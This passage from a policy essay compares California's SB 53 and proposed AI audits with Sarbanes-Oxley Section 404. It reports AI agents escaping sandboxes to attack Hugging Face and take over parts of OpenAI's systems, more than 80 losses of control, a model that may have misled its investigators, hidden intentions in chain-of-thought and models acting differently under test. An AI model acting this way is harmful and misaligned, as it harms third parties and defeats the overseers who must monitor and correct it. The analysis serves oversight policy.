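OpenAI did act on the Critical level a few weeks later. In August it said that Astra, an upcoming model that had not taken part in the attack, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The pause did not halt development, but it is evidence that the voluntary framework affected what the company did.

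The legal framework was less useful here. In it, OpenAI says it runs models in sandboxes, sealed environments that restrict outside connections by default. An inspector visiting in June could have confirmed that the sandbox existed and still missed the flaw. The framework also applies mainly to models OpenAI has released, and to internal ones only "in some cases," so it is unclear how far it covered the unreleased model.

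### California's investigation and lawsuit

In August, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on September 29 he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office also said it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

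On November 16 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The title page of the complaint cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. It does not cite SB 53, but the state could still rely on breaches of other statutes because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. Bonta wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's business practices and impose civil penalties.

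The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI trains and experiments with models without the safeguards in its public products, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public by saying it tested models under strict control. Other incidents in the complaint include intrusions into a foreign government's health data and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's systems.

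No court has ruled on these allegations. The attack could have been both foreseeable, as the state claims, and unprecedented, as OpenAI describes it, since a company can foresee a danger that has never occurred. If the state wins on its claim about internal policies, any company with a voluntary framework could face legal consequences for telling the public that it is keeping a promise when it is not, even if the promise is outside the SB 53 framework.

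The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. It admitted to more than 80 losses of control but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state struggled to get basic facts even with subpoenas, so a confidential summary that the company writes itself is unlikely to reveal much more.

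### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks in August. Its new procedures, described by Fortune (2026), require automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. This allows up to an hour between detection and pause, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours. But the time limits apply only once the monitors detect something, and in July OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

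The company also began monitoring more of its models' use of software tools. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (roughly, a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Many jobs stayed on hold while OpenAI moved them to more secure environments. In a statement quoted in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), the company said it was also restricting internet access and tightening control over model weights.

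Part of the new monitoring depends on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have found that this text does not always reflect what drives a model's behavior. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions.

These changes go beyond paperwork, although it is too early to know whether they have made failures rarer. OpenAI said they had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," which a company would not usually accept just for appearances.

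The attack is a more likely cause of the changes than SB 53. The changes followed it within weeks, OpenAI presented them as a response to it, and the law does not require any of them. The state may have added to the pressure, since the hearing and the start of the investigation also came in August. OpenAI had also published a framework before any law required it to, which gave outsiders a standard for judging its response.

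On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems better throughout development. Darren Kimura, a chief executive, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors may find the cost harder to absorb than OpenAI would. If the new duties applied only to large developers, as most of SB 53 does, start-ups would be exempt, and the burden would be heaviest for developers just above the revenue threshold.

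OpenAI's proposal would also define a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but not the one in which agents took over parts of OpenAI's own systems.

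## What the Section 404 record predicts for AI developers

SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so forecasts of its effects have to rely on evidence from older rules. Some writers have already turned to accounting. The preprint *Sarbanes-Oxley for AI* (2026) argues that AI developers resemble public companies before the 2002 Act, because they know far more than outsiders do and report on themselves without independent verification. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare the system card that a developer publishes with a model to a company's financial statements. They compare the developer's safety and security measures to internal controls, and say an auditor should assess how effective they are. They think financial auditing offers both a model and "cautionary tales."

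The five predictions below are inferences from the accounting research, not claims by these writers. They bear on whether documentation duties will build real risk management or produce careful documents and little else.

### How documentation could make developers safer

A company that must publish how it decides whether a model is too dangerous has to work out a procedure first. Its staff can then cite the published commitment when a manager wants to skip a step. Substantive compliance is most plausible when someone inside the company also has the job of checking that the procedure is followed.

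*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that reports to the board, not to senior executives, and examines whether the company's risk management works. Most board members work part-time and depend on information from executives, and the head of internal audit would tell them how far to trust it.

In the earlier example, a developer's staff skipped the second approval for access to unreleased model weights for four months. An internal auditor could compare the access log with the approvals, find the gap and tell the board before anyone stole the weights. Schuett also suggests harder tasks, such as asking why the company tests for some dangerous abilities and not others, and challenging how a model's builders interpret its test results. Pausing development would be so expensive that staff might adopt a "box-ticking mindset" and follow a promise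 to pause only superficially. To detect this, Schuett would have auditors attend meetings and interview staff as well as read documents.

The accounting record gives some support to Schuett's proposal for internal audit at AI developers. WorldCom's internal auditors exposed its fraud, and heads of internal audit said Section 404 had restored basic checks that had lapsed. But Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors slow decisions down, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that executives can capture the auditors. Brundage and colleagues describe a similar risk at Boeing, where 39% of the employees who certified aircraft on the US regulator's behalf perceived "undue pressure" from management.

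When Schuett wrote, no leading developer appeared to have an internal audit team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance or whether they followed their own safety frameworks, although outsiders did test particular models. They think internal audit could fill the assurance role in Commitment 8 of the EU code. They describe one arrangement in which a chief auditor on staff brings in outside specialists, which limits how many outsiders see sensitive information.

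*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined the "trust but verify" approach to frontier AI, and its supporters expect the benefits to come more slowly. Ziosi and colleagues argue that lawmakers know too little to write good technical rules but can't safely wait, so SB 53 collects evidence for better rules later. On this view, the law could succeed even if the first frameworks are poor. Regulators made a similar revision in 2007, when they rewrote the standard for control audits. California's November 2026 recommendations may begin such a revision, but the incidents that prompted them became public without any report under SB 53.

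Good records may also help protect developers from liability. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) note that US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, so a developer with thorough records can show that it took care. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that records of good governance can reduce liability. But a convincing record may do so whether or not it reflects real work, as Krawiec argued about corporate ethics programs. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge this danger, describing how Japan's nuclear industry followed formal procedures before the Fukushima disaster while practicing "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable safety problems.

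### How developers could comply and change nothing

Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) objects that SB 53 requires developers to describe their practices but not to prove that those practices work. It argues that a law like this at Chernobyl would have created only "an appearance of regulatory oversight," and it cites the 2008 financial crisis as evidence that disclosure fails. This is a poor criticism of Section 404, because accounting law requires only accuracy, and a bank can report a dangerous position accurately. The criticism is fair when applied to a safety law, since an accurate description of a dangerous practice protects people only if someone acts on it.

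SB 53 does not require a developer to reduce the risk if it finds that a model it has released could help someone make a biological weapon, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group adds that a developer could write that it does essentially nothing about such risks because it considers them unimportant. A developer that has promised more can withdraw the promise by publishing a new framework, although it must give its reasons.

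In the most pessimistic version of this forecast, a developer complies honestly with the law. It publishes a clear framework, follows it fully and files each summary on time, but its models are as dangerous as they would have been without the law. Section 404 would not allow quite the same outcome, because the 1977 law behind it requires companies to have adequate controls.

### Five predictions

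The accounting research does not settle which forecast is right, but it suggests how developers and auditors will behave under particular rules.

| Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will seldom report a weakness in their safeguards before an incident exposes it | High | Investigators trace ten serious incidents to weak safeguards, and developers had reported the weakness beforehand in at least five |
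| Outside audits will change little unless someone inspects the auditors | Moderate | Auditors whom nobody inspects regularly find serious failures, and developers fix them |
| Punishing developers for candor will make them less candid | Moderate | A developer pays a penalty because of its own admissions, and developers disclose as much over the next two years as before |
| A duty to follow their own frameworks will lead developers to make vaguer promises | Moderate to high | The share of promises that an outsider could mark as kept or broken rises over several versions, without a law requiring it |
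| Early costs will bring pressure for exemptions, and lawmakers will narrow or delay some duties | High for the pressure, moderate for the result | By the end of 2031, no legislature or regulator has exempted any developers or postponed a duty because of cost |

### What developers will admit

Fewer than a third of restating companies had disclosed the relevant control weakness beforehand, even though Section 404 required it. SB 53 does not generally require AI developers to disclose such weaknesses, so they have even less reason to do so.

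AI developers do admit some limitations. OpenAI, for example, acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work independently for long periods. But a company can more easily admit that a model is hard to measure than that its own staff ignored a rule. Internal auditors might tell the board about such a lapse sooner, but the public might still hear no more than it does now.

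Rice and colleagues found that, after restating, companies that had disclosed weaknesses fared worse than companies that had not. The prediction about candor rests on this finding, which is only moderate evidence that the companies suffered for their honesty.

SB 53 could create a similar imbalance. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* describes a good-faith exception that protects developers who reasonably but wrongly say their safeguards work. A developer that truthfully reports breaking its own framework admits a violation that the exception does not excuse.

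California's lawsuit against OpenAI may provide an early test. The complaint cites more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI disclosed to investigators. If those admissions increase the penalty, lawyers at other developers may advise them to disclose less. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by lowering the penalty for lapses a developer reports before anyone is harmed and raising it for lapses it conceals.

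### Who would inspect the auditors

PCAOB inspections seem to have made control audits more rigorous, which supports inspecting AI auditors. This does not show that audits are useless without inspections. The inspections began before Section 404 audits did, so researchers have no Section 404 audits from before inspections to study.

Illinois will soon provide a comparison. Auditors there must assess a developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026). But *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditors will judge each developer against its own framework rather than a standard of adequate safety. Illinois also has not created a body to inspect the auditors.

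California's SB 813 requires the state to write, by January 2028, criteria for approving verifiers and procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or lack independence. But the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not provide for routine inspections. It also lets developers pay the verifiers that assess them, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

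Brundage and colleagues propose a closer copy of the PCAOB. A private non-profit body would set standards for AI auditors, inspect their work and revoke the accreditation of those that fail, while governments would approve its standards. It would be private partly so that it could pay enough to compete with the industry for staff. To check an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access and compare their conclusions. Several of those proposing the body work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would gain from more demand for audits, but the proposal would also subject such organizations to outside discipline.

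Congress is considering a similar approach. The Great American AI Act, the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would let a federal center license auditors, review their findings, and suspend or discipline those that break its rules. Its successor, the FRONTIER Act, keeps licensed auditors who report to federal overseers, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. The White House has also been reviewing a proposal for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Lawfare. The regulator would be modeled on FINRA, the private body that oversees US stockbrokers.

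Even with inspections, auditors would still depend on the companies they examine. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages between agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

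The Institute for Law & AI would make developers buy liability insurance instead of choosing their own auditors. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would risk its own money, so it has a better reason to look carefully. But a catastrophe could cost more than any insurer could pay. Kierans and colleagues describe the same problem in nuclear power, where US law caps liability for radiation damage at the insurance available to the industry. An insurer might therefore work hard to prevent a $100 million loss but have less reason to distinguish a $10 billion loss from a $100 billion one.

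### Why promises may become vaguer

Two invented clauses show what a developer gains from vague wording. One developer writes:

> Before release, two employees who did not build the model will give the final version our 200-question biological weapons test. If the model answers more than 60 correctly, we will not release it until an outside evaluator confirms in writing that our safeguards blocked at least 990 of 1,000 attempts to obtain such answers.

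A competitor writes:

> We will conduct appropriate biological risk assessments before significant releases and apply safeguards proportionate to the risks we identify, drawing on outside expertise where useful.

An auditor can ask the first developer for the testers' names, the answer sheet and the evaluator's letter. If the model answered 73 questions correctly and there is no letter, the developer broke its promise. At the competitor, the auditor can confirm only that someone considered the assessment appropriate. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights quotes a real example, "we may also solicit external expert input," and says such promises "cannot be meaningfully audited."

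Suppose a framework contains 20 specific promises and the developer has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year:

expected violations = 20 × 0.05 = 1

The developer therefore faces an expected penalty of up to $1 million a year, plus bad publicity. It could avoid most of this by rewriting its promises to resemble the competitor's clause.

Section 404 does not bind a company to its own written procedures, so it offers no close parallel to AI laws that do. The nearest accounting result is Thompson's finding that companies were more likely to label apparently serious errors as minor when a restatement could cost executives their pay. Evidence from AI developers adds some confidence to the prediction that they will promise less in documents that legally bind them. OpenAI left its explicit promise to halt development out of its SB 53 framework, and Anthropic also kept its voluntary policy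 separate from its legal one.

A developer can also meet a specific promise without making its model safer. The first developer could adjust its model until it answered exactly 60 questions correctly. Brundage and colleagues warn that companies tend to optimize for whatever an auditor measures. If lawmakers set minimum requirements, as Americans for Responsible Innovation recommends for federal law, a developer would gain less by promising little. But lawmakers would then have to choose the test and keep it up to date.

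### Early pressure for exemptions

Complying with Section 404 at first cost far more than regulators had estimated, and Congress and the SEC later exempted successive groups of companies from the outside audit. Technology companies are already resisting AI audits, though they have not yet paid for any. An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that its seven members could not know enough about every industry that uses AI, and lawmakers removed the commission on August 24, 2026. The software trade group BSA welcomed the change and a clause confirming that developers don't have to undergo an audit, but still called the bill premature.

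OpenAI and Anthropic, however, endorsed the Illinois law, and OpenAI later asked California for stricter rules. The biggest developers can spread the cost of an audit over more revenue, so the strongest pressure for exemptions will probably come from those just above the $500 million threshold. New incidents could make lawmakers reluctant to grant exemptions, so the prediction that they will narrow or delay the rules warrants only moderate confidence.

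### Where accounting is a poor guide

Accountants have an agreed standard to apply. *Financial Assurance*, by the US government agency NTIA, explains that the SEC recognizes a private board's accounting standards as authoritative. Auditors can disagree about a difficult contract, but they know which rules apply, and a restatement later shows that the published figures were wrong. There is no comparable standard for how much help with a weapon makes an AI model too dangerous. In a letter quoted in the California committee's analysis, industry groups call AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and complain that it lacks standard procedures. These groups have an interest in avoiding audits, but supporters of AI auditing also say that its standards are immature.

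The lack of a standard makes vague promises more likely, since developers can't refer to an accepted test. It also weakens the case that inspecting auditors will improve their work, because inspectors need a standard to judge an audit against. And it makes the prediction that developers will seldom report weaknesses harder to test. After a company restates its accounts, researchers can check whether it had warned of weaknesses, but a weak AI safeguard that has not yet failed may leave no public trace. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that SB 53's reports will help lawmakers develop standards. Such standards would make the accounting record a better guide to how AI developers will behave.

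An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, a problem that rarely arises with accounting software such as an invoice-matching program. An auditor could therefore follow every step correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion, so inspecting auditors' paperwork would help less than it does in accounting.

Researchers could compare thousands of companies on either side of the Section 404 thresholds, whereas SB 53 covers about five to eight companies, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Suppose four of eight developers must have audits, and the audits cut each one's yearly chance of a serious incident from 40% to 20%. There would still be a 40% chance that, in a given year, at least as many audited developers as unaudited ones had an incident. Tests of these predictions will therefore have to rely mostly on detailed case studies.

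The small number of AI developers strengthens the case for inspecting their auditors, because an audit firm with few possible clients has much to lose by offending one. Regulators could also inspect every audit each year, which the PCAOB can't do. Exemptions would matter more than they did in accounting, since excusing two developers could remove a quarter of the industry from a law's reach.

Investors lose money when accounts are wrong, and they charged companies more for capital after bad control reports. That gave managers a reason to fix weaknesses, but also a reason to hide them. Most people whom an AI-assisted attack could harm own no shares in the developer and have no contract with it. If investors don't penalize safety weaknesses, developers may disclose more of them than the accounting record suggests, but they would also have less reason to fix them. Many small public companies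 exempt from the outside audit already behave this way, reporting ineffective controls year after year. Heavy fines or lawsuits would restore both the incentive to fix safeguards and the incentive to hide weaknesses.

Companies often pay their suppliers in much the same way each year, so last year's control audit is still somewhat useful to investors. Gomez and colleagues report that major AI models come out roughly every 110 days, a rate at which about three would appear between annual audits. Brundage and colleagues say an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically when the facts behind them change. They would combine periodic audits with continuous monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

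Rapid change makes it more likely that a weakness will cause an incident before anyone reports it, and frequent reviews would add to the pressure for exemptions. Rapid change also gives developers a legitimate reason to avoid precise promises, since a test written in January may be useless by June. A vague framework is therefore weaker evidence of evasion than it would be in an industry that changes more slowly.

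Gomez and colleagues expect findings about a model's behavior to go out of date soonest, and findings about who may approve a release or overrule a safety team to last longest. An annual audit modeled on Section 404 should therefore work better for the missing approvals on model weights than for the biological weapons test.
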